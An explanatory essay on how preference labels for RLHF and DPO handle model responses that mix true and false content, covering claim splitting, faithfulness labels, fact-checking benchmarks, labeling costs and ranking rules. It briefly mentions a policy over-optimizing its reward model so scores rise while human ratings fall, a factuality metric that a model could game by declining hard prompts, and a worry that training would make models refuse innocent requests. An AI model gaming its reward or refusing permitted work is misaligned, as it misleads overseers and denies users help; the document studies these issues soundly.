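# Preference labels for language model responses that mix true and false content

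## What a preference label records, and why mixed responses are hard to label

A preference label records which of two responses a person judged better. A response is any text that a language model produces for a prompt, including a summary. Companies that build language models pay or ask people, called labelers, to provide thousands of these labels, then train the model towards the kind of response the labelers chose. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many responses are mixed, meaning they contain both accurate statements and false or misleading ones. The labeler then has to weigh an error in one response against whatever the other lacks, but the label records only the final choice.

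An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) contains one such case. In that paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The post in this case is by a woman who is planning her wedding and has to look at dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14. She fears that trying on dresses will make her cry and that her mother-in-law will take offence. She also finds it almost impossible to get her bridal party together to prepare anything.

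In summary A, the poster doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether her bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues judged A inaccurate because the poster never wrote that she had doubts about trying on dresses. They judged B entirely accurate but thought it missed the general essence of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

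The researchers chose this example to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how common that trade-off is. It was the clearest of ten comparisons that had at least four votes, with at least 40% going to each summary. But most comparisons in their training data had only one labeler. If one of these seven people, drawn at random, had judged the pair alone, the inaccurate summary would have had a four in seven chance of winning, or about 57%.

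### From a vote to a training signal

Each training example is a pairwise comparison, made up of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for asking people to compare responses, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Labelers often record more than which response they prefer. Those who worked for Stiennon and colleagues rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. The files OpenAI released include this rating, an identifier for the worker and, in some cases, notes on how the worker understood each summary before seeing the post. The training step uses only the choice. Anthropic's early work also reduced ratings on an eight-point scale to a choice for training, as Lambert notes.

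To turn choices into something a model can optimize, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. With equal scores, each response wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Inverting the formula gives a gap of only 0.29 for a vote of four to three.

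A reward model is a network that learns to produce these scores. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by adding a final layer to a summarization model, so that it put out a single number for a post and a summary. For each label, with $r_w$ the score of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model already scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 point above the winner, in which case training pushes the scores harder. With the seven votes on the wedding dress pair, the gap would settle at 0.29 if nothing else affected those scores. With a single vote for A, the gap would not settle at any value, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The rest of the data limits the gap, since one network has to fit all the comparisons at once.

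Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Left alone, this would drive the model towards odd texts that happen to score well, so the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs, so a summary that had become ten times as likely as at the start lost about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty keeps the model's text varied and similar to the text the reward model was trained on. When the researchers weakened the penalty too much, labelers liked the summaries less while the predicted scores kept rising.

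Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalized objective and used a known result about it. The best possible model under that objective gives each response its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this means that the score of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

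$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost. Before training both ratios are 1, the implied chance of winning is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the winning text and lowers that of the losing text, by more when the model has the pair in the wrong order. The update applies to the two texts as wholes. With the majority vote on the wedding dress post as its label, DPO would make the invented doubt about trying on dresses more likely, along with the sound statement about the bridal party, and it would make the accurate summary less likely.

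These parts have stayed in use longer than the models of 2020 and 2023. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still organizes its chapter on human feedback around comparison labels, Bradley–Terry reward models, penalized optimization, and DPO and its variants. It is less clear how much current commercial models depend on human labels. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

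### What one bit leaves out

Training uses one bit, A or B, to record the comparison between two whole texts. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no threshold above which a response is true or good enough, and a label on two false responses has the same form as a label on two sound ones. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

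The label also doesn't record where an error is. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a response to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there, which is false. The second says that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. In the illustration, a reward model built on preferences gives the whole text −0.35, while a reward for factuality alone gives the first sentence −0.5 and the second +0.5. The single negative score indicates that something was wrong, but it penalizes the true sentence along with the false one.

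Wu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people struggled to reliably compare the overall quality of outputs that mixed different kinds of fault. Their own workers agreed more closely about each kind of error than about which of two outputs was better, which the researchers attribute to the error types being defined more concretely.

Labelers may notice many faults that a preference label doesn't record. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, by CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), labelers compared pairs of answers to difficult questions about long documents. They highlighted the passages they liked and disliked, ticked reasons for each highlight, and then chose the better answer. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer and liked 0.5, so a pair drew more than nine complaints on average, and the choice between A and B records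 none of them. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and a stronger model would presumably draw fewer complaints. A disliked passage is also not always false. The whole procedure took only 9% longer than a bare comparison, 455 seconds per pair against 419. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparison was already difficult, since labelers had to read both long answers closely and reason about them.

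A large set of labels can recover some of the information each label leaves out. If responses with a certain kind of error lose often enough, a reward model can learn to score that error lower even though nobody has pointed it out. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of people in human-written summaries, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person. Their larger reward model scored the original higher than the altered version 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one did so 92.9% of the time. This is good evidence that one-bit labels can teach a model something about accuracy. But the test was easy in one respect, because the two versions differed only in the swap and the false one had no advantage to offset its error. In the wedding dress pair, the response with the error also has better coverage, and the majority vote trains the reward model to treat that coverage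 as outweighing the error.

### Accurate, useful or liked

A labeler who voted for summary A may have found it more accurate, found it more useful, or just liked it more. The researchers judged B more accurate but thought A could fairly be called more useful. The four people who chose A may have noticed the invented doubt and chosen A anyway, or they may have missed it, and their labels would be the same either way.

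Usefulness depends on who is reading and why. Someone skimming Reddit for posts about wedding trouble loses little by A's error. Someone about to advise the poster might spend the reply on whether she should try on dresses at all, which she never asked. Stiennon and colleagues made their own opinion the standard for their project. The task was to produce summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Their instructions named several qualities and ranked them roughly, without a fixed rule for trading one against another. This gives labelers a standard to match, but it is the opinion of a research team whose members often disagreed. The researchers warned that their own labels would probably be the wrong gold standard for tasks where people differ about what good behavior is.

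Liking is an even looser standard. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert explains that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste into one number, along with the effects of the labeler's culture and the interface. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that labelers always have a preference to record. They draw on decades of behavioral research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the setting. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The argument is strongest for value judgments like these. A labeler who checks a statement against a document probably has less room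 to make up an answer.

Accuracy has a ground truth, so the correct answer doesn't depend on who gives the label. Anyone can check a summary against the original post to see whether the poster wrote that she had doubts about the dresses. If all seven labelers had chosen A, A would still have been inaccurate. In mathematics, developers build preference pairs without a labeler by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Lambert describes preferences as what the field uses when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems. A mixed response fits neither case, because some of its statements are right or wrong, while its tone, emphasis and choice of what to include are matters of judgment, and the labeler gives a single preference covering all of them.

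One way to address this problem is to collect two judgments. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) uses AI judges twice, once with a stated criterion in view and once without it, on the premise that no single signal can establish both that a response meets the criterion and that meeting it makes the response better overall. The general judgment still combines factual accuracy with fluency, coherence, depth and safety, so the judges assess accuracy separately only if it is the stated criterion.

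Recording accuracy takes some care even for a one-sentence summary. Stiennon and colleagues called summary B entirely accurate. The poster wrote that she worried about crying and giving offence, but in the summary she thinks she will do both. A strict checker could mark that as an error, and a lenient one could let it pass.

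## Marking what is true, false and misleading in a response

The strict checker and the lenient one would each be right about the wedding dress summary by their own rules, so someone has to decide what counts as an error before labelers mark any. The labelers then divide the response into pieces small enough to be simply true or false, and label each piece. Labeling the pieces doesn't catch responses that leave the reader with a false belief even though every piece is true.

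### Choosing the standard

A response is faithful if it agrees with a given source document, and factual if it agrees with the world. It can be one without being the other. If a web page wrongly lists a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, where the service is free, a summary that repeats the fee is faithful but false. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study of model-written summaries of news stories and similar texts, includes an example of the opposite case. One story covered a Booker Prize shortlist and identified the year only as the prize's 46th. The summary called it the 2014 shortlist, which is correct but can't be learned from the story alone.

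Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as rules for spotting a hallucination, the field's word for invented or false content. Take a model's answer $a$ and a short reference answer $R$, and let $R \vDash c$ mean that the reference supports claim $c$. A label of 1 marks a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \nvDash c$$

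$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \ \text{ if some claim } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \vDash \neg c, \text{ or is specific, checkable and false}$$

A claim fails the first rule if the reference doesn't mention it, and fails the second only if it contradicts the reference or is false. If the question is what color a clear sky is and the reference is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the first rule and passes the second. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" fails both because the founding date is wrong.

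To find out how much the confusion matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small open models to 300 questions. One person labeled all the answers by the second rule, looking things up where the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Seven AI models then judged the same answers under different instructions. When the researchers told GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to count any claim the reference did not support, it flagged 381 answers that the human labeler had passed and passed only 4 that the labeler had flagged. When the instructions spelled out the second rule, the false alarms fell to 76 and the misses rose to 47. Agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78, depending on which model had written the answers.

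GPT-5.4 made no obvious mistake in the first round, since it applied the standard in its instructions, but it would be a mistake to read its labels as labels of truth. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, disagreed with the human labels 127 times under the first instructions and 112 times under the second, so the same wording led two strong models to apply quite different standards. In a control experiment that varied the length and layout of the instructions separately from the rule, only the rule made a detectable difference to the labels from a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini. The study is limited because its main labels come from one person and 258 of the answers were cut off at a length limit. But human labelers who are given a source text and asked which response is more accurate face the same choice of standard, and their preference labels won't show which one they used.

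Whether a claim is true can also depend on the date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a set of labeled claims taken from AI answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question is whether Japan would abolish a gift tax exemption from 2024, and another is whether the Apple Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. For 39 of the 85 questions, the correct answer can change over time, in some cases within days. Each label therefore carries a date, normally the day the researchers collected the evidence, and a claim counts as true if it held on that day. None of the 14 earlier datasets compared in the paper ties its labels to a date in this way. Preference data has a similar problem, because a label that was right when it was made can keep penalizing a response that has since become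 correct.

The standard must also specify which sources count as evidence. Niwa and colleagues fixed a list of web domains before searching. The list covers Japanese government bodies, universities, verified companies and organizations, newspapers and broadcasters, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly on certain topics. They left out two fact-checking sites, where labelers could have found a finished verdict. All labelers saw the same pages for each claim, up to a maximum of ten.

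This makes the labels easier to reproduce, but labelers could not settle 29% of the claims from the pages they had, even though all but two claims came with at least one page. Claims that something has *not* happened needed a special rule. For example, if a response stated that the weather agency had made no announcement about extreme heat, labelers marked the claim as supported when none of the pages mentioned one. Such a label can be wrong if the search that produced the pages missed a relevant one.

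### Splitting the text into claims

Min et al. (2023), in *FActScore*, checked biographies that language models had written. They broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each carry a single piece of information, and looked for each one in a knowledge source. Most researchers now call such statements claims. If $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in response $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, the score of the response in *FActScore* is

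$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The factual precision of a response is the share of its claims that the source supports. A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, scores 75%. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, and ChatGPT reached 58% in 2023. The formula does not reward completeness. A biography with only two claims, both supported, scores 100%, and a model can decline every difficult prompt without lowering its score.

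*OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact has the same weight, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The second is the easiest to fault, since it counts an error in the answer to the user's question the same as an error in an aside. The first fails more often than one might expect, as the green jacket example below shows.

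Splitting a response into claims can remove the context needed to check them. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives an example. If the source is "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", then the truth of "He eats an apple" depends on who "he" is. Niwa and colleagues had a language model restore missing context while it split the responses. The model first cut each sentence into claims, then replaced pronouns and incomplete names, restored missing times, causes and comparisons, and added the sentence's unstated assumptions. Finally, it checked that each claim was concrete enough to verify.

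Labelers found only 20 of the 1,952 claims the splitting model produced impossible to interpret. That count leaves out any claims that were clear but had changed in meaning. For example, one response stated that calling an ambulance in Japan "normally" incurs a fee. If the splitting model had dropped "normally", labelers would have seen a clear claim that the response never made.

Labelers can guard against this by reading the claim inside the full response, as they did in this study. But the extra context can make AI checkers less accurate. When Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small Japanese model, only a claim and the passage that settled it, the model called 54% of claims supported. When they added the question and the full response, it called 93% supported, even though they had told it to judge only the claim. All four small models tested lost accuracy with the added context, apparently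 because they took the rest of the response as evidence for the claim. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost much less.

Some researchers label whole sentences rather than separate claims. Ding and colleagues labeled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, also had people label sentences, in answers to questions about source texts of up to 94,000 characters. No model has to produce the sentences, so none of the content is lost or altered. But one sentence can contain both true and false claims. A sentence in the set by Ding and colleagues says that the fighter Conor McGregor is defending his title for the eighth time and that he and his opponent are on bad terms. According to the source, the eighth defense is the opponent's, so the labelers marked the whole sentence as contradicting the source, whether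 or not the second half was correct. Counting by claims could make this text half right instead of entirely wrong, so error rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

Smaller units have the opposite weakness, because splitting can hide an error in how two pieces fit together. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes a summary of an article about the world's oldest person, who had just died at 117. The summary gives her date of death as March 5, 1898, which is the day she was born. The source mentions both her death and that date, and only the link between them is false. Any labeler can refute the claim that she died on that date, but the error is lost if the split separates the death from the date. Niwa and colleagues tracked such details by asking labelers to mark the shortest part of a false claim that could be rewritten to make the whole claim correct.

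### Labeling each unit

In 2020, Durmus and colleagues had labelers answer four questions about a sentence: whether it made sense, whether its grammar was sound or had minor problems, whether it was faithful to the source, and, if not, whether its information was absent from the source or conflicted with it. The first question dealt with sentences that people could not agree to call faithful or unfaithful, such as one in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5–3. The scheme had no separate category for a true statement that the source doesn't contain, such as the year of the Booker shortlist.

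In VeriGray, a dataset by Ding and colleagues, $D$ is the document, $s$ is the sentence under review, and $E$ is knowledge of the world, excluding knowledge of the language itself. The notation $D \vDash s$ means that the document implies the sentence.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-Fact | $s$ states nothing to check | An offer to tell the reader more |
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, and $D$ contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in $s$ | Investigators opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday, as in the document |
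| Implicitly-Supported | $D \vDash s$, but some part of $s$ takes an inference | "This is not the first time" a city got the championships without bidding; the document reports an earlier case |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | McGregor's eighth title defense, when it is his opponent's |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $D$ and $E$ together imply $s$ | The green jacket |
| Fabricated | $D$ does not contradict $s$, and $D$ and $E$ together do not imply it | A golfer ties a record with two holes-in-one, when the record was the day's total of five |
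| Ambiguous | Different readings of the text lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the year may date the protests or the move |

The labels form a decision tree. A labeler first asks whether the sentence states a fact. If it does, the labeler checks it against the document and gives it one of the two supported labels if the document alone implies it. If the document neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, the labeler searches the web. If outside information supports the sentence, the labeler marks it Out-Dependent and must cite a reliable page. Otherwise, the labeler marks it Fabricated. When a sentence has more than one reading, the labeler goes through the tree once for each and marks the sentence Ambiguous if the results differ.

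In the green jacket case, the document is a news story reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, at a younger age than anyone before him, and received his sixth in 1986. The summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A labeler who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will probably see a plain paraphrase, while one who doesn't will look for the Masters wins in the story and not find them. Without a rule, the label depends on who gets the sentence. With the VeriGray tree, both labelers should choose Out-Dependent, the first by noticing that the link between the jacket and the Masters comes from outside the document, and the second by looking it up.

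An earlier dataset, FaithBench, had a "benign" label meant to cover such cases, for additions that a reader finds acceptable or welcome. Ding and colleagues objected that this label depends on the reader's taste. FaithBench's labelers had all marked the Booker summary as consistent with its source, and Ding and colleagues relabeled it Out-Dependent.

In the same project, Ding and colleagues instructed AI judges to accept a summary sentence that was weaker or less certain than the document, but to treat a stronger or more certain one as a candidate for Fabricated. Under this rule, the wedding dress summary that turns the poster's fears into expectations and the one with the invented doubt would probably both fail. A labeler could then no longer prefer one for being free of errors, and would have to judge which error was worse.

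Across all models, 74% of the sentences in VeriGray were faithful and about 15% were unfaithful, most of them fabricated. About 9% were Out-Dependent, meaning they needed outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, wrote unfaithful sentences about 6% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, only 3%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the gray area will probably matter for longer. About 16% of GPT-5's sentences were either Out-Dependent or Ambiguous, so its error rate would be about 6% if labelers accepted them all and about 22% if they rejected them all. That gap is larger than most differences between good models.

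Labels for factuality need slightly different categories. JSFactCheckBench labels each claim Supported, Refuted, NotEnoughInfo or Unevaluable. NotEnoughInfo covers statements that may well be true but that no available page confirms, such as the exact minute of a baseball player's birth. Unevaluable covers opinions, advice and vague measures. The claim that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students is unevaluable, but it would be checkable if it included a figure. Unevaluable claims make up 9% of the set, and a labeler who is asked only for true or false can easily overlook them.

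NotEnoughInfo and Fabricated are easy to confuse. Fabricated counts against a summary, because a summary should contain only what its source supports, while NotEnoughInfo counts neither for nor against a claim about the world. For text that should rest on a source, Chen and colleagues call content that conflicts with the source an intrinsic hallucination, and content that nobody can verify from it an extrinsic hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations take more work to establish, because somebody has to read the whole source to show that it contains no support for a sentence, whereas one passage is enough to show support. Ding and colleagues found that labelers spent more time locating evidence than on anything else, and built a tool that highlighted the likely passages.

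Even with clear categories, labelers need a way to settle disagreements. Niwa and colleagues let a Supported or Refuted label override a NotEnoughInfo, because it comes with evidence for or against the claim. When one labeler chose Supported and another Refuted, the majority decided. These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, and two further people discussed the rest. Two people then relabeled 50 claims, and 94% of the labels matched. But they received the passage that the original labelers had used, so the check tested how people read the evidence, not how they search for it.

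### True statements that mislead

A response can pass every step so far and still leave its reader with a false belief. Suppose somebody asks what it costs to go to hospital by ambulance in Japan, and the model replies only that calling an ambulance is free. The claim is true, so the factual precision is 100%. But the hospital may charge for the treatment, and a reader who doesn't know that could expect to pay nothing. A labeler who checks each claim will find nothing to mark, because the problem is an omission.

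Zhang and colleagues looked for misleading text in summaries made entirely of words copied from the source. Programs that produce such summaries are called extractive summarizers, and most of them pick whole sentences. The researchers ran 16 of these programs on 100 news articles, which gave 1,600 summaries. Two labelers found at least one of five kinds of problem in 484 summaries (30.3%), even though a checker who looked up each sentence would find it in the article.

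| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word like "that" or "she" now refers to something else | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | Two passages now seem connected in a way they were not | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A link such as "but" has lost the passage it refers to | 171 (10.7%) |
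| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

An article about Mount Everest provides examples of the first four. Its first sentence says that most climbers who try don't reach the top. The article continues, "But they do leave their trash," and "that's why" a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and carry waste down. One program copied the first sentence and the one about the army team but left out the statement about trash. Its summary therefore wrongly implies that the team is going because most climbers don't reach the top.

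Another program, which copied fragments of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". According to the article, the climbers died trying to climb the peak, but a reader of the summary would conclude that they died cleaning up trash. A third summary opened with "But they do leave their trash", so its readers couldn't tell what the "But" contrasted with.

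Claim-by-claim checking can miss these errors if the person or model splitting the summary takes missing context from the source article. If they fill in "That's why" from the article, they correct the error, and the labeler checks a true claim that the summary's readers will never see. If they fill it in from the summary itself, the claim is that the army team is going because climbers fail, which a labeler can refute. The context should come from the response and the question, since that is all the reader has. Niwa and colleagues took context from these two sources, though they were studying answers to questions and had no source article to draw on by mistake.

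Labelers cannot find misleading selection by checking claims one at a time, even if they split the response well, because each claim is true. In one case, two labelers thought readers would wrongly conclude that some football players and professional wrestlers had won an eating contest by finishing 13 pounds of steak. A summary can also mislead through its tone, by giving a far more positive or negative impression than its article does. To record these problems, a labeler has to judge the response as a whole and write down the false belief a reader would take from it.

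People agree less about whether a summary is misleading. For problems of reference and connection, the two labelers discussed their differences until they agreed. For misleading information, each reviewed the cases that only the other had marked, and could keep the original answer. At least one labeler called 149 summaries misleading, and both did so for 79. The published figure of 4.9% counts only those 79, and the labelers may have had different reasons even for these. Counting all 149 would have given 9.3%.

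Most of the problems in the 30.3% total were incomplete references and connections, which confuse the reader more often than they deceive. Incorrect references, incorrect connections and misleading selection add up to 160 cases, so at most 10% of the summaries gave a clearly false account of the article. The programs date from 2022 or earlier, and current models usually write their own sentences and have little trouble with pronouns, though Zhang and colleagues point out that all five problems can occur in freely written summaries too. Misleading selection seems the least likely of the five to become rarer as models write better, because it doesn't depend on clumsy writing.

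### What full checking finds, and what it costs

JSFactCheckBench gives an idea of what labelers would find if they checked every claim. Its 170 responses contain 1,913 claims, or 11.3 per response. Labelers found 929 of them supported and 250 refuted, so 21% of the claims they could settle were false. Eleven models wrote the responses, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions come from rumors that had already fooled people, so this figure doesn't tell us how often current models are wrong on ordinary questions.

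The labelers also recorded how each claim relates to the question. A main claim answers the question directly, fully or partly, and would still serve as an answer if shown alone. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" is a main claim, while "It became the capital in 1869" is supporting detail. A quarter of all claims were main claims, fewer than three per response. Of the main claims that labelers could settle, 22% were false, about the same rate as for supporting claims.

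Niwa and colleagues tested six AI models as checkers, giving each the relevant part of the page that the labelers had relied on. All six judged main claims less accurately than supporting claims, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best overall accuracy, at 75%, with 77% on supporting claims and 67% on main claims. Because supporting claims outnumber main claims, overall accuracy mostly reflects how well a checker judges the claims that matter less to the person who asked.

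Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim. According to the paper's appendix, this covered three independent judgments at about $2.50 and three minutes each. For each judgment, a labeler read the question and the response, went through up to ten web pages, chose the labels and copied out the evidence. The whole contract cost about $14,600.

At this rate, checking a response with 11.3 claims costs about $85, and checking both responses in a comparison costs about $170. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Checking that many comparisons would cost about $11 million if the responses were as long as those in JSFactCheckBench. The Reddit summaries would cost far less because they are much shorter and come with their source attached. Using one labeler per claim instead of three lowers the cost to about $28 per response, $57 per comparison and $3.7 million for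 the set, but no second labeler would catch a passage that the first one missed. Checking would still take over an hour per comparison, while the labelers in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues needed seven minutes to choose between two long answers.

Checking is cheaper when the evidence is all in one place. Min et al. estimated that having people check 6,500 model-written texts would have cost $26,000, or $4 each. They used Wikipedia as the standard, which saves labelers from searching the wider web but leaves them without evidence for anything Wikipedia doesn't cover.

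Another way to save money is to check only the main claims. With three labelers per claim, this would cost about $21 per response, plus the cost of identifying the main claims. In JSFactCheckBench, it would have left 180 of the 250 false claims unmarked.

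## Ranking two responses that both contain errors

Even if labelers have marked every claim correctly, someone still has to decide how much to penalize each false claim and reward each true one. The published rules for this differ enough to change which response ranks higher.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of how many planets the solar system has to show that some errors matter more than others. Suppose a user asks this question and gets three responses. Response A wrongly answers nine, then makes nine true claims. Response B makes four true claims, including the correct answer of eight, and one false claim, that Venus is the planet nearest the Sun. Response C makes two true claims about how planets form but never gives a number.

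### Overall judgment with ordered criteria

The simplest rule is to let labelers read everything and decide, guided by a list of qualities. For comparing summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues listed six, generally in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They expected labelers to learn how to weigh them against each other through practice and feedback.

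The instructions listed essence first, clarity second and accuracy third. They defined accuracy as whether the summary contains the same information as the post, so a labeler could count an omission as an inaccuracy. The four people who voted for the wedding dress summary with the invented doubt may therefore have followed their instructions exactly, since the other summary missed the essence of the post.

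A year later, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) asked labelers to judge summaries of novels mainly on coverage, accuracy and coherence. They added a fourth criterion, abstraction, mainly for summaries of longer stretches of text, and let labelers decide how much it mattered. Labelers could mark a summary down on coverage for including trivial details as well as for leaving out important ones.

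The researchers told labelers to judge each summary against its own length, so that longer summaries wouldn't win just by containing more. If one summary had 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the other had 200, labelers were to ask which had made better use of its token budget. By this rule, response A gets no credit merely for making ten claims.

In the book project, a summary counted as accurate if it agreed with the text the model had been given. For longer stretches of the book, that text was a series of earlier summaries, usually written by a model, so a summary that repeated a mistake from them still counted as accurate.

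Judging each response as a whole takes little work, and it lets labelers consider things that counting claims would miss, such as a misleading selection of true statements. But two labelers following the same instructions can reach opposite verdicts. One may think the wrong number ruins response A, while another gives it credit for nine true details.

### A cap on the score after any error

To evaluate finished models, Stiennon and colleagues also had labelers rate single summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For accuracy, a summary could get at most a 5 if it included anything the post contradicted or didn't mention, however small. A summary with at least one substantial error of this kind got a 4, and one that was completely wrong or made up got a 1. A 7 required no incorrect statements and no misleading implications, so a summary could lose points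 for being misleading even if it stated nothing false.

If the scale were adapted to the planets question, A would score 4 because its error is substantial, B would score 5 and C would score 7. Under a cap, adding true claims can't make up for an error. The cap also separates A from B without arithmetic, since the labeler only has to decide whether an error is substantial.

But the scale hardly distinguishes one small error from six, because both can get a 5. It also penalizes long responses more. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and one with 30 claims has a 79% chance.

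C gets full marks for accuracy even though it doesn't answer the question. It would do badly on the coverage scale, where a summary missing one important piece of information gets a 4. Stiennon and colleagues had no formula for combining the scales, so the labeler also had to judge the overall score.

### Truth first, usefulness second

Another rule is to compare responses on truth and use usefulness only to break ties. If truth means having fewer false claims, C ranks first with none, A and B tie with one each, and B ranks above A because it answers the question. If truth means factual precision, C still ranks first, but exact ties are rare, so usefulness hardly ever affects the ranking.

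According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a set of models trained to follow users' instructions, put helpfulness to the user first when they made the training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers explained that doing the same in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. One worry was that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocent ones.

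A mixed response could therefore win a comparison in the training data and lose the same comparison in the evaluation, without any labeler making a mistake. The reward model was trained only on the comparisons in which labelers put helpfulness first.

Under the evaluation instructions, labelers were to prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, or medical or legal advice. If two responses were about equally helpful but wrong or harmful in different ways, labelers were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. OpenAI suggested that labelers decide borderline cases by asking which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

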